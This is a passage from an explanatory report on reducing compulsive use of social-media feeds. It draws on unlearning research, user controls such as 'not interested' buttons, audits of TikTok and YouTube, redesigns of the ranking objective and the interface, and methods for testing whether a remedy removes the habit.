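Bogen and colleagues argue that much of the confusion about unlearning comes from using one word for two goals. Removal takes away the influence of particular training data, while suppression makes particular outputs less likely, and neither guarantees the other. Their examples come from generative AI, where a company could delete every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man from the training data and still have a model that can draw something very like him. They also describe an image model that could draw Mickey Mouse on request even though its only training pictures of him were personal photographs. Conversely, a filter could block such pictures while the model's weights still reflected the copyrighted pictures in its training data.

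They also point out that it isn't obvious which data to remove. Deleting only the official Spider-Man pictures would leave pictures of people in Spider-Man costumes at Halloween, but deleting everything about spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would ruin the model for other purposes. Someone trying to remove a gambling habit from a feed would similarly have to decide whether to delete data on poker, football and get-rich-quick videos.

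A feed chooses from a catalogue of existing items, so a company can make sure that a particular video never appears. In that respect, a feed is easier to control than an image generator. But Bogen and colleagues distinguish a model's outputs from what people do with them, and compulsive use is something people do, since a video that is harmless at lunchtime may keep someone awake at three in the morning.

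They expect unlearning to have limited benefits for policy and doubt that it will ever ensure full compliance. For compulsive use, a policymaker would have to decide whether the aim is to erase records, hide certain videos, or reduce the time people regret spending. A company could achieve the first aim, with a mathematical proof of exact unlearning, without reducing its users' compulsive use.

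## Buttons and resets that let users correct their own feed

Users can adjust their own recommendations without waiting for a company to retrain its recommender. TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X have a "not interested" button, some apps let people filter out topics or words, and Instagram users can reset their recommendations. These tools usually change the user's stored profile or lower the scores of certain posts. They seldom change the weights that all users share, and they don't change the objective the recommender is trained to optimize.

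### What each control changes

When someone presses "not interested" on a suggested Instagram post, the app stops showing them that author's posts and tries to demote similar ones, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*. Removing an author's posts is simple, but to demote similar ones the system has to infer what the person objected to, which a single press often leaves unclear. Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022) gives the example of someone who asks Facebook to show less after a cousin posts about a new convertible. That person may want fewer posts about cars or fewer posts from the cousin.

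Facebook's "Show Less" button is unusual because it also affects the shared model. Pressing it lowers the scores of that post and similar ones, and a neural network uses the press, along with the person's other activity, to compute their profile. Engineers also train the network on everyone's presses, so it can predict what people who have never used the button would like to see less of. But this prediction is only one of many signals in the ranking, and Meta decides how much it counts.

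Topic settings apply to a whole category. TikTok's user leaflet, *Control your scroll*, lists an option to see more or less of certain kinds of content. Keyword filters are narrower. In *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search* (2025), which draws on interviews with 14 TikTok users, people found that filters blocked the words they had chosen but not the genre. Someone who blocks "casino" may still see a poker clip whose caption doesn't use that word.

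The Instagram reset goes furthest, removing the earlier data behind a person's recommendations (MacRumors, *Instagram Tests Recommendations Reset for Fresh Start*, 2024). The feed then adapts again to whatever the person interacts with (Meta, *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset*, 2024). The app also offers a review of the accounts the person follows, but the person has to do the unfollowing. This review is useful because followed accounts carried much of the algorithm's lasting influence in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X.

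After a reset, a feed still needs some basis for choosing posts. Made Wahyuda, a search-engine specialist, told The Jakarta Post (2025) that after he used the reset, Instagram seemed to choose posts for a single man of his age. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible because the shared model still holds what it has learned from other people. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the reset. If the person's behaviour and the algorithm's objective stay the same, the old mix will probably return, as it did in the invented feed that engineers wiped to zero.

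### One press against hundreds of views

Boeker and Urman (2022) point out in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* that users can take back a like or unfollow an account but can't "unwatch" a video. A correction therefore has to outweigh the user's viewing history.

Suppose someone has watched 300 casino clips for 30 seconds each, and immediately presses "not interested" on the next one. A very simple system that forecast their behaviour from this record alone would predict about 30 seconds of viewing for another casino clip, and a 1 in 301 chance of another press.

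X's published weights can turn these forecasts into a score. At 0.004 points per second, the 300 views are worth 36 points in total. If a press subtracts w points, the next casino clip's score falls from 0.12 to (36 − w)/301.

| Cost of a press | Score after 300 views | Score after 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (equal to one 30-second view) | 0.119 | 0.120 |
| 5 (the size of X's weight for a reply) | 0.103 | 0.115 |
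| 43 (X's cost for "not interested") | −0.023 | 0.077 |

If a press counts only as much as one view, it changes almost nothing. A press is enough when it brings the score below zero, because any post with a positive score then ranks higher. That takes a penalty above 36 after 300 views and above 120 after 1,000. With X's figure of 43, one press outweighs just under three hours of viewing, and the person with 1,000 views would have to press three times.

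Real recommenders also draw on other people's behaviour, so a press can count for more or less than this. Meta doesn't publish its weights, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for Instagram. The effect also depends on how many past reactions the system uses. If it used only the last 100, a press that subtracts about 12 points would outweigh the others, but it would stop counting after another 100 clips.

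### The 2026 audit of TikTok

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how TikTok's mobile app responds when users try to correct their feeds. They used a sock-puppet audit, running artificial accounts with scripted behaviour and recording what the app recommended.

To compare the controls fairly, the researchers needed several accounts with the same history. They recorded the messages that one account's app sent to TikTok while it played videos, then sent equivalent messages from new accounts. In a trial with four of these clones, the share of cooking videos in the next 200 recommendations was statistically indistinguishable from the original account's and much higher than in three fresh accounts.

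Each run had three phases of 200 videos:

1. An account searched for a topic and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through its main feed, watching every video on the topic in full and skipping the others within two seconds.
2. Four clones of the account tried to get rid of the topic. Two skipped every video, while two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "not interested".
3. In each pair, one clone continued as before and the other went back to watching the topic.

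The researchers did this five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting, using six new accounts per run, or 90 in total. Two accounts in each run skipped everything, for comparison.

TikTok's feed adapted quickly. In the first phase, 44.5 percent of the videos were on topic when the topic was cooking or sports betting, and 38 percent when it was fitness. For an account that skipped every video, 8.5 percent were about cooking and 1.5 percent were about each of the other topics.

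In a separate experiment, cooking made up 30.5 percent of the feed for clones that kept watching it, 16 percent for those that skipped it, and 4.75 percent for those that used the button. The last figure was not significantly different from the figure for accounts with no interest in cooking.

The table gives the results of the 15 full runs. A relapse means the clone that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than its partner.

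| Topic | Button beat skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button is more powerful than its critics might expect. The clones that pressed it had just watched each video to the end, so each press overcame the effect of a full view. But they pressed it on every video the researchers' software recognised as on the topic, which few people would do.

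Skipping worked less well, and may be even less effective for real users, who probably skip less consistently than a script does. In an interview published by the University of Washington (2024), researchers who had studied real TikTok users' data said scrolling past a video faster seemed to have little effect.

In the relapse test, the clones stopped pressing the button and also started watching the topic again. The audit therefore measured how the feed responds to a lapse, and can't show whether a correction fades when the person does nothing. Someone who goes back to cooking videos may have changed their mind, and if so the feed has responded correctly, but someone trying to stop betting has more reason to want the correction to last through a lapse.

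The threshold for a relapse was also strict. If one clone received 10 videos on the topic out of 200 and its partner received 20, the test would not have counted the difference. The button's effect may therefore have partly worn off in more than five of the 15 runs. The audit also does not show what happens over weeks, because 200 fifteen-second clips last less than an hour.

Kaplan and colleagues are cautious about applying their results to people. Their accounts never liked, shared or commented, had only one interest at a time, and didn't replace an old interest with a new one. Real users might do better by finding something else to watch. The researchers tested the app at only one point in time and didn't test TikTok's keyword filters or its option to refresh the feed. They also note that a statistically significant improvement can still fall short of what users expect.

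### Earlier tests on YouTube

An older study, *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), reports the largest experiment with real users, run by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to a group. Depending on the group, pressing the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "not interested", a "don't recommend channel", a request to remove the video from the volunteer's history or, as a placebo, nothing. Another group had no extra button.

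Between December 2021 and June 2022, 22,722 participants received almost 568 million recommendations. The researchers counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the person had already rejected. Research assistants judged the similarity of 44,434 pairs of videos, and the researchers trained a machine-learning model on those judgements to classify the rest.

Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports that "don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of bad recommendations compared with the placebo. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29 percent, a dislike 12 percent and "not interested" 11 percent. The rate of bad recommendations ranged from 39 percent with the placebo to 22 percent with "don't recommend channel", according to Tubefilter (2022). These rates come from pairs of videos that Mozilla considered high-risk, so they don't mean that people disliked 39 percent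 of everything YouTube recommended.

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) report a very different result, obtained two months after Mozilla's trial ended. In August 2022, 139 sock puppets each watched 40 videos on one of four political or anti-religious topics, then used one method up to 40 times to try to remove the topic. "Not interested" removed 88 percent of these recommendations from the homepage on average, the most of any method. Deleting videos from the watch history removed 77 percent, and "don't recommend channel" removed 49 percent.

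The same button prevented 11 percent of unwanted recommendations in Mozilla's study and 88 percent in Liu and colleagues' study, probably partly because the second study used it more persistently. The 6,147 Mozilla participants who rejected any videos rejected about five each over the whole trial, and otherwise used YouTube as they liked. Liu and colleagues' sock puppets pressed the button repeatedly and watched nothing in between. Mozilla also included recommendations in the sidebar beside a playing video, where Liu and colleagues found that none of the methods had a significant effect. They think those recommendations depend more on the video that is playing than on the viewer's earlier feedback.

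Neither figure is a good estimate for a typical user. Liu and colleagues collected only ten homepage recommendations per account at each stage, with five accounts for each combination of topic and method. Mozilla set a demanding standard by expecting a single press to stop similar videos. Its researchers acknowledge in the *Quantitative study* that one press may not justify removing a whole subject, and that people's later viewing may have given YouTube a reason to bring it back.

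### Whether the controls give people control

Meta argues that these tools let people say directly what they want. It points out that some people like a post and then ask to see less of its kind, perhaps because they have had enough. A system that learned only from likes would get this wrong. YouTube said in a statement quoted by 9to5Google that its controls deliberately don't filter out entire topics or viewpoints, since this could create echo chambers. That is a reasonable concern about politics, but a poor reason to keep showing gambling videos to someone who has asked not to see them.

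The European Commission considers TikTok's controls ineffective, but the 2026 audit supports the companies on one point, finding that a person who presses the button consistently can change what the feed contains. Kaplan told Northeastern Global News (2026) that people should use the button because it generally works better than swiping past. The researchers also want TikTok to make it work reliably for every topic. TikTok had not replied to the university's request for comment when the article appeared.

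The claim that users control their feed is weaker when applied to the feed's goals. As with Facebook's reels, most of the predictions Meta lists for Instagram's suggested posts concern viewing, scrolling or clicking. Only one predicts an explicit preference, the chance that someone would press "interested" if asked. Users can influence these predictions, but they have no button to change how much Instagram values the extra time they spend.

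### Whether compulsive users would press the button

None of these studies measured compulsive use, so the evidence on who would use the controls is indirect. Liu and colleagues surveyed American adults who use YouTube and estimated that 44 percent didn't know about the "not interested" button. On TikTok, the button is in the share menu or appears after a long press. Nine of the 14 TikTok users in the interview study scrolled past unwanted videos, and only two used the button.

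Even among Mozilla's volunteers, only 27 percent rejected any videos, though about a sixth had no extra button to press. Liu and colleagues note that people in Mozilla's trial were more than twice as likely to give feedback when the button was clearly visible on each recommendation.

People who lose a lot of time to an app have more reason than most to look for such a tool. Most participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment set time limits when offered the chance, but they could do so in advance. Pressing "not interested" means deciding in the middle of a session, when compelling videos discourage it. Jane Ardaneshwari, a digital detox coach, told The Jakarta Post that addicted people find it especially hard to recognise their situation. This is a practitioner's opinion, but if she is right, they may be among the least likely to press the button, even though they need it most.

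"Not interested" may also fail to express what the user wants to change. Someone who watches until 3 a.m. may have been interested in every clip and still wish they had stopped at midnight. If they use the button to remove sports betting, the recommender will replace it with other videos it predicts they will watch. Those videos might be less harmful, or they might keep the person up just as late. The TikTok audit could not measure whether viewing time changed, because its accounts scrolled through a fixed 200 videos in every phase.

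## Redesign: changing the training objective and the interface

A "not interested" button is little help to someone who stays up until 3 a.m. watching clips that do interest them. To help that person, the company has to change what the feed optimises for or how the app presents it. From the smallest change to the largest, it can:

1. change the weights on the forecasts its system already makes;
2. add a forecast of how people would answer a survey about each item;
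3. train for a long-term target, such as whether people come back the next day;
4. add a penalty that makes certain outcomes costly, or a constraint that rules them out;
5. change the interface, for instance by altering endless scrolling, autoplay or notifications.

All but the last work by changing which items people see.

### When a worthwhile clip outranks a compelling one

Suppose a user has a 0.8 chance of watching clip A to the end and a 0.3 chance of judging it worthwhile. For clip B, the chances are 0.5 and 0.7. A system that forecasts only viewing will put A first, however little weight it gives to viewing. To put B first, engineers need a forecast of people's judgements as well. If v is the weight on viewing and s is the weight on the survey forecast, the scores are:

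A = 0.8v + 0.3s

B = 0.5v + 0.7s

B ranks first if 0.4s is greater than 0.3v, so the survey weight has to exceed 0.75 of the viewing weight.

| Survey weight, if the viewing weight is 1 | Score for A | Score for B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.85 | A |
| 0.75 | 1.025 | 1.025 | Tie |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.20 | B |

This assumes that the survey forecast is accurate. Survey answers are scarce, and a model trained on few examples tends to produce forecasts close to the average. If it gave A a 0.45 chance of being worthwhile and B a 0.55 chance, the gap would shrink from 0.4 to 0.1, and B would need a survey weight of more than 3 to rank above A. A company could therefore add a survey to its ranking formula without changing the feed much.

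In an endless feed, clip A is one swipe away when it is ranked second, so the new ranking helps only if there are enough clips like B to fill the session.

### Forecasting survey answers

Several platforms already rank partly by such forecasts. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), YouTube described doing so in 2019, and Facebook has forecast whether people would call a post worth their time. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better on some types of content than on others.

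TikTok has survey answers for fewer than one in ten thousand video views, according to *USM* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024). In one survey, the company asks people whether they liked a video, and in another, whether the video is suitable for TikTok. It predicts the answers for other videos, multiplies each prediction by a weight, and adds the results to the ranking score, as in the example above.

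TikTok's engineers correct for missing survey answers in two ways. Some people are much more willing to answer than others, so the engineers estimate each person's chance of answering and give more weight to answers from reluctant people. An answer from someone who completes one survey in a hundred counts ten times as much as one from someone who completes one in ten. The engineers also train a "teacher" model on the real answers, use it to guess the answers for all the other views, and train the final model on those guesses. This provides far more training examples without collecting any more opinions from users.

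After the launch, reports fell by 1.75 percent and dislikes by 2.57 percent. These are useful gains, but the surveys cover videos that people dislike or find unsuitable. They don't measure whether people regret the time they spent watching, which they can do even if they liked every video.

In January 2026, Facebook's engineers described a similar model for Reels, the app's short videos. Every day, the app asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video on screen matches their interests. The engineers convert each answer to a yes or a no and adjust for the kinds of people who tend not to respond.

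Thousands of answers a day are very few for a ranking model of that size, so the engineers left the main model in place and trained a small one on top of it. The small model takes the main model's forecasts, along with some extra information about the person and the video, and learns which combinations go with a yes. For example, it might learn that a long predicted viewing time signals real interest only when a like is also probable. It then estimates the probability that a video matches the person's interests. Meta uses this estimate when choosing candidate videos and later to raise or lower their final scores.

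Meta had previously inferred people's interests with rules of thumb. According to the surveys, only 48.3 percent of the videos these rules picked as matching a person's interests actually did. The new model raised this to 63.2 percent. It also found 66.1 percent of the videos that did match, up from 45.4 percent.

In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent and low ones fell by 6.84 percent. Total engagement rose by 5.2 percent, which is hard to interpret because the survey measures interest rather than regret. The model also brought people back to the app, which was one of the criteria Meta used to judge it.

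A survey about regret would measure the problem more directly, but the answers might be hard to use in Meta's method. The small model gives two clips the same score if their forecasts and features match, even if someone regrets watching one and is glad to have seen the other.

Timing is another difficulty. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as a direct reflection of people's true satisfaction. That seems too generous when people answer mid-session, because they haven't yet managed to stop watching and might judge the session differently afterwards.

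*Before You Scroll Again* (2026) scores how much people regret a whole session rather than a single clip, and tries to predict that regret from the circumstances and from wearable sensors. Average regret was higher when people had come to social media from an app associated with work. One participant described opening an app to look up something important and getting caught in short videos. The same videos might have been welcome on a long train journey. Part of the regret comes from what the person had meant to do, which a survey about one clip doesn't measure.

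### Asking people whether they will come back

Meta has also tried asking people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *Retentive Relevance*). The researchers compared this question with two existing ones by testing how much each answer helped a model predict whether the person would return to watch videos the next day. The model already had data on the person's activity that day and over the previous four weeks.

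| Survey answer added to the model | Number of answers | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 78.0% |
| Whether the video matched the person's interests | 58,872 | 78.2% |
| Whether it was worth their time | 76,263 | 78.0% |
| Whether they would return for more like it | 63,708 | 83.0% |

Meta then trained a simple model to predict the answer to the new question. If the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76, the video's score gets a fixed boost. If it is below 0.38, the score gets a penalty that grows as the chance falls. Between those thresholds, the score stays the same. In a two-week A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03 percent and taps on "not interested" fell by 2.6 percent.

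The table gives some reason to doubt Bakhshi and colleagues' conclusion that what is good for users is also good for the platform's growth. Knowing whether a video had been worth someone's time did not improve the prediction of whether they would come back. This might be because one video is a small part of anyone's day, but an answer about returning did improve the prediction, and it also concerned a single video. People seem to come back for reasons that have little to do with whether the last video was worthwhile, and habit may be one of them.

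A company that chooses its survey questions by how well they predict return visits would drop the question about worthwhile time, which of the three comes closest to measuring regret.

### Whether a retention target removes compulsive use or rewards it

There is a reasonable case for training recommendation algorithms on return visits rather than session length. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people give up a feed that has become too moreish, meaning too hard to stop consuming. A system trained on session length would keep making the feed more moreish until they left. Training on return visits would discourage this, because people who give up the feed stop returning.

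But people leave only once they are worse off overall. In the earlier table of invented feeds, the moreish feed cut the user's benefit from 5 to 1, and the user still opened it. A target that counts only return visits would give that feed the same score as the original.

Habit further weakens return visits as a training signal. Allcott and colleagues found that people who were paid to use social media less cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using it 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Heavier use now presumably raises later use in the same way, so a system rewarded for return visits would be rewarded partly for a habit it helped form.

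Allcott and colleagues point out that a habit isn't necessarily bad. A person may return because they have learned where to find good videos about woodwork. The harm comes when habit combines with poor self-control, and a count of return visits doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

A retention target discourages compulsive use that eventually drives people away, but rewards compulsive use that keeps them coming back. It is probably better than maximising minutes of use, but it is a poor remedy for a habit people can't break. A company could improve it by counting visits only up to a daily limit that the user has set in advance, though this would help only people who set limits.

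### A second module that discourages long sessions

A penalty subtracts from a system's score whenever an unwanted outcome occurs. In the table of invented feeds, the moreish feed and the feed with longer-lasting interest both produced sessions of 14 items. Subtracting one point for each unwanted item would reduce the moreish feed's score to 10 and leave the other at 14, so the system would no longer score them equally. A constraint would be stricter. For example, it could rule out any feed that produced more than two unwanted items per session. Both methods require data on which items were unwanted, which a real app's logs don't contain.

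In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) tested a penalty on simulated users. They divided the recommender into two modules. The engagement module gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. The other module gains a point when the user avoids content and loses one when they use the app for too long. Both modules keep a running average of how well each option has worked, weighted toward recent results.

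The simulated users choose between a healthy activity, waiting, and an action that can lead to social media use. They value each action by combining a planned value with a habitual one:

Q = βQ_planned + (1 − β)Q_habit

A lower β represents a person who relies more on habit and less on planning. Suppose planning gives a healthy activity a value of 2 and the app a value of 1, while habit gives them values of 1 and 4. With β at 0.8, the healthy activity scores 1.8 and the app 1.6. With β at 0.5, the app scores higher, at 2.5 to 1.5. In the simulation, a short visit can also turn into a long one, which has unpleasant after-effects.

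For comparison, the researchers ran a recommender with two engagement modules. Users who found most content addictive usually ended up in a pattern the researchers classed as addicted, while those who found little of it addictive gradually left the platform. When one module discouraged long sessions, more users settled into alternating between the app and healthy activities. But many of them eventually quit the app, which a company would be unlikely to accept.

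Slowing the engagement module's learning helped because it gave the other module time to adapt. The best version let both modules learn from every interaction. It substantially reduced addiction for all types of user, kept moderate use stable, and still worked when the researchers increased the number of content options from 4 to 16. Some addiction persisted in the hardest conditions.

### Penalising changes in what people want

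The modules of Livella and colleagues respond to long use. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, deals instead with a recommender that gains engagement by changing people's tastes. Its objective adds up three scores for whatever item the user picks:

- how well the item suits the person's current preferences;
- how well it would have suited the preferences they started with;
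- how well it would suit the preferences they would have developed if the feed had been random.

Suppose months of recommendations have turned someone who used to like gardening videos into a gambling enthusiast. A casino clip now does well on the first score and badly on the other two, so the system gains much less from having changed that person's tastes.

The researchers tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. They made some preferences easier to satisfy than others, so that a recommender trained for long-term engagement could increase it by shifting users towards the easier ones. The table gives the average total scores.

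| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained for the long term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, long-term training produced the most engagement by giving people things they would not originally have wanted at all. The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement fell by 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company like TikTok, whose engineers counted a rise of 0.01 percent across the app as a gain, would not. However, engagement was only about 8 percent lower than with the recommender trained only on the next choice.

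A real company can't look up its users' true preferences, but it does have logs of what they chose, so the researchers also trained the recommender on a model of users built from logged choices. The results were encouragingly similar, with scores of 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43.

The method also depends on which preferences it uses as the baseline. If someone already had a gambling problem when the measurement began, their baseline includes gambling, and the penalty would discourage the feed from leading them away from it. The penalty also does not cover harm that leaves preferences unchanged, such as when a feed keeps someone up until three in the morning.

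### What simulated users can establish

Both penalties work on simulated users that the researchers designed. Livella and colleagues marked certain states as prolonged use and attached bad consequences to them, so the second module could detect excessive use. Carroll and colleagues knew their users' exact preferences and could compare them with the baseline. They used simulation partly because nobody can observe a real person's true preferences, which they needed to check their estimates.

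The simulations therefore suggest that if a company could detect overuse, or a harmful change in someone's tastes, it could train a recommender to avoid it and still have a feed that people use. The penalty might instead have made the feed useless or driven everyone away, as it nearly did in the unpaired version. But the simulations don't show how to detect either problem, and the size of their effects can't be used to predict what would happen on TikTok. Real people may react to a less compelling feed by opening a different app, but the simulated users had only one.

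### Autoplay and endless scrolling

A change to the interface can reduce compulsive use without any forecast of what people will regret. In the invented moreish feed, 80 percent of items carry people on to the next one before they have considered leaving. Suppose the app paused after half of those, for long enough that the person made a decision. The figure would fall to 40 percent, and the number of unwanted items per session from 4 to about 0.7. Sessions would shorten from 14 items to 10.7, and the user's benefit would rise from 1 to 4.3, with the same videos in the same order. (The calculation ignores the annoyance of the pauses.)

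The clearest evidence on autoplay comes from *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), which randomly assigned 76 American Netflix users to keep autoplay on or switch it off for between 10 and 17 days. It then compared each group's viewing records with those from the previous six months.

Switching autoplay off reduced viewing by 21 minutes a day relative to the other group. Participants had been watching about 50 minutes a day before the study. Sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter, and the gap between episodes grew by only 24 seconds, so people were stopping earlier, not just taking longer to start each episode. The time between sessions did not change significantly, which suggests that they didn't compensate by coming back sooner.

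It is less clear that participants were glad to have autoplay off. About half of those who had switched it off planned to turn it back on, mostly for convenience, and about a third planned to leave it off. They answered without knowing how much less they had watched. Before the study, 95 percent of participants had said they felt in control of their time on Netflix, yet the setting made a large difference to how long they watched. Both groups also watched more than usual during the study, perhaps because it had drawn their attention to Netflix, so the 21-minute difference means that viewing rose by less with autoplay off, not that it fell.

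Removing a feed reduces scrolling more than reminding people of their goals. In *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), average daily scrolling on Facebook fell by 73 percent among people whose newsfeed the researchers had removed, and by 42 percent among those who kept it but received reminders of their goals. Participants described using Facebook more deliberately, for example to message people. The groups had only about 15 people each, but the drop in the reminder group is interesting because those people could still scroll as much as they liked.

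*Can't Stop* compared three ways of interrupting people after 15 minutes of continuously scrolling through short videos. People took a median of 7 seconds to stop after a pop-up suggesting a break, 28 seconds with vibrations that grew stronger, and 56 seconds with dark spots that gradually covered the screen. The pop-up also suited impulsive people best, perhaps because they needed a clear signal.

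In about 14 percent of cases, the person was scrolling again within five minutes, and the study counted only those who then continued for another 15 minutes. It also had no comparison group without interruptions. People stopped a median of 7 seconds after an interruption, which is too quick to be a coincidence, but some may have stopped for the money, because the researchers paid them for each questionnaire they completed and the questionnaire appeared only once they had stopped scrolling.

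More unusual interruptions can also work, at least in a laboratory. In *Seeing Your Mindless Face*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) periodically showed 84 people cues such as their own face on a live camera, and found that these cues helped participants stop watching short videos.

### Limits and notifications

Time limits cut use by about as many minutes a day as switching off autoplay did at Netflix, though by a smaller share of people's total use, and the evidence for them is stronger. The tool that Allcott and colleagues offered reduced social media use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, and the effect lasted for the full 12 weeks of the trial. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which is a better sign that people didn't want the minutes they gave up than anything in the Netflix study.

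The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, and they think the tool alone would have achieved less. Most phones now have a similar tool, but it is often hidden in a menu and lets people override a limit immediately. In the experiment, some participants had to wait two, five or twenty minutes before they could extend a limit. The delay is meant to reduce temptation by having people decide about a few minutes from now rather than about the next clip.

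Telling people to use an app less is a much weaker intervention than redesigning it. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments with more than 870 people, some of whom were told to keep their social media use to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Most of them exceeded the cap, and the instruction did not improve their mental health. The experiments tested advice rather than a change to the app, so they aren't evidence against redesign. They suggest that a limit works better if people choose it themselves and the software enforces it.

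Notifications affect how often people open an app, while pauses and autoplay settings have little effect on that. In *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (2016), 30 people turned off all notifications for a day. They felt less distracted and more productive, but worried more about missing important information and felt less connected to their friends. A company could avoid some of this worry and disconnection by keeping notifications for messages from friends and dropping those that advertise new videos.

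An interface change can also lose its effect if the objective stays the same. Suppose an app pauses after every tenth clip, but its recommender is still rewarded for viewing time. The recommender will probably learn from the logs which clips are best at getting people to continue past the pause, and place them just before it. The tenth clip might become the first half of a story that ends after the pause. To prevent this, engineers would also have to reduce the reward for viewing time.

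## Testing whether the habit has gone

A pause after every tenth clip might shorten sessions in its first week and do nothing by the third month, once the recommender has adapted to it. Anyone who checks only the first week will think the remedy worked. An engineer inside the company can guard against this, and against several other mistakes, by following six steps:

1. Before changing anything, write down the harmful behaviour, how to measure it, and how large a fall would count as success.
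2. Record a baseline for several weeks.
3. Apply the remedy to a randomly chosen group and leave a similar group on the old version.
4. Compare everyone assigned to each group, including people who have since quit the app.
5. Repeat the comparison for the heaviest and the youngest users.
6. Test again after several rounds of retraining.

An outside auditor usually can't change the feeds of real users, but can follow the same steps with artificial accounts or volunteers.

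### Choosing the measure and the threshold

Viewing logs are poor at identifying compulsive users, although they are the obvious way to measure an algorithm's habit of keeping people in the app. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (Yang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,590 TikTok users with a version of the Bergen scale and analysed the viewing histories that 107 of them donated. The people most likely to be addicted watched for an average of 87 minutes a day, against 50 minutes among the least likely, and came back every four to five hours instead of every nine. Their sessions were hardly any longer, though, at about eight and a half minutes. The researchers also trained a model to identify the likely addicts from how much they watched, how often they returned and how cheerful the videos were, but it found fewer than half of them.

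Measuring only session length would have missed the main difference between these groups, and even fuller logs can't replace asking people whether they wanted to be using the app. *Better Feeds*, a guide to recommender design by Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), suggests tracking the share of people who use an app for an excessive number of hours, at night or during school, and combining this with surveys about sleep, regret and unwanted use. A company could also offer both groups a tool for limiting their own use, as Allcott and colleagues did, and compare the limits people set.

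A company has to choose its measure before testing a remedy because it tracks so many metrics. If it tests a useless remedy on 20 unrelated metrics at the usual 5 percent significance level, there is a 64 percent chance that a false effect will appear on at least one.

A lawsuit by the state of Kentucky describes a test that used the wrong measure. According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the complaint alleges that TikTok judged its time-limit prompts for teenagers by three metrics. The first was whether press coverage made people trust the app more, and none was reduced screen time. In TikTok's own experiment, the prompts cut average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. These are one side's allegations, but a remedy judged this way could pass its test while barely changing how long teenagers use the app.

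Showing that a habit has gone is also harder than showing that it has shrunk. A small test will often find no significant difference between a repaired feed and one that never had the habit, even if the habit is intact. A better test is whether the whole confidence interval for the difference falls below a threshold, such as one extra unwanted minute a night. An estimate of 0.3 minutes with an interval from −0.2 to 0.8 passes, but an estimate of zero with an interval from −8 to 8 fails because the habit could still be adding several minutes. Auditors can use new accounts to approximate a feed that never had the habit, but a company may have nothing suitable for comparison. It can then show only how much the remedy reduced the habit.

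### Keeping the control group separate

Use of an app changes over time whatever the company does. *When TikTok Time Adds Up* (Gallagher, 2025) summarises a Washington Post analysis of 800 American TikTok users, in which light users went from 32 minutes a day to 71 over five months. If a remedy had held them to 50 minutes, a before-and-after comparison would have shown a rise of 18 minutes and made the remedy look like a failure. Comparison with a control group would have shown that the remedy reduced use by 21 minutes a day.

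Random assignment isn't enough if both versions of a recommender train on the same logs, because each version's performance then depends partly on data the other generated. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error symbiosis bias. They found signs of it in a real experiment that boosted recent content in some countries but not others. In the control countries, engagement with the boosted content was higher where people's viewing had overlapped more with viewing in the treated countries.

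In the invented feed from the discussion of retraining, each round changed the share of late-night clips, x, to 0.2 + 0.6x, and cutting the 0.2 to 0.1 lowered the resting point from 50 percent to 25 percent. If engineers test that change on some users but both versions learn from everyone's logs, the 0.6 multiplies the average share across all users, which is the same for both groups. The groups therefore differ by only 10 points, however many users are in each. A full launch would lower the share by 25 points, so the test would miss more than half of the effect.

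Training each version only on its own group's data avoids this, but both versions then perform worse because they have less data, especially the one with the smaller group. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes full separation as often infeasible. One compromise is to compare two groups of equal size, each with its own training data, and leave all other users out of the analysis. Brennan and colleagues used simulations to test another, which assigns each cluster of similar users to a single version so that most of the data relevant to a person comes from users of the same version.

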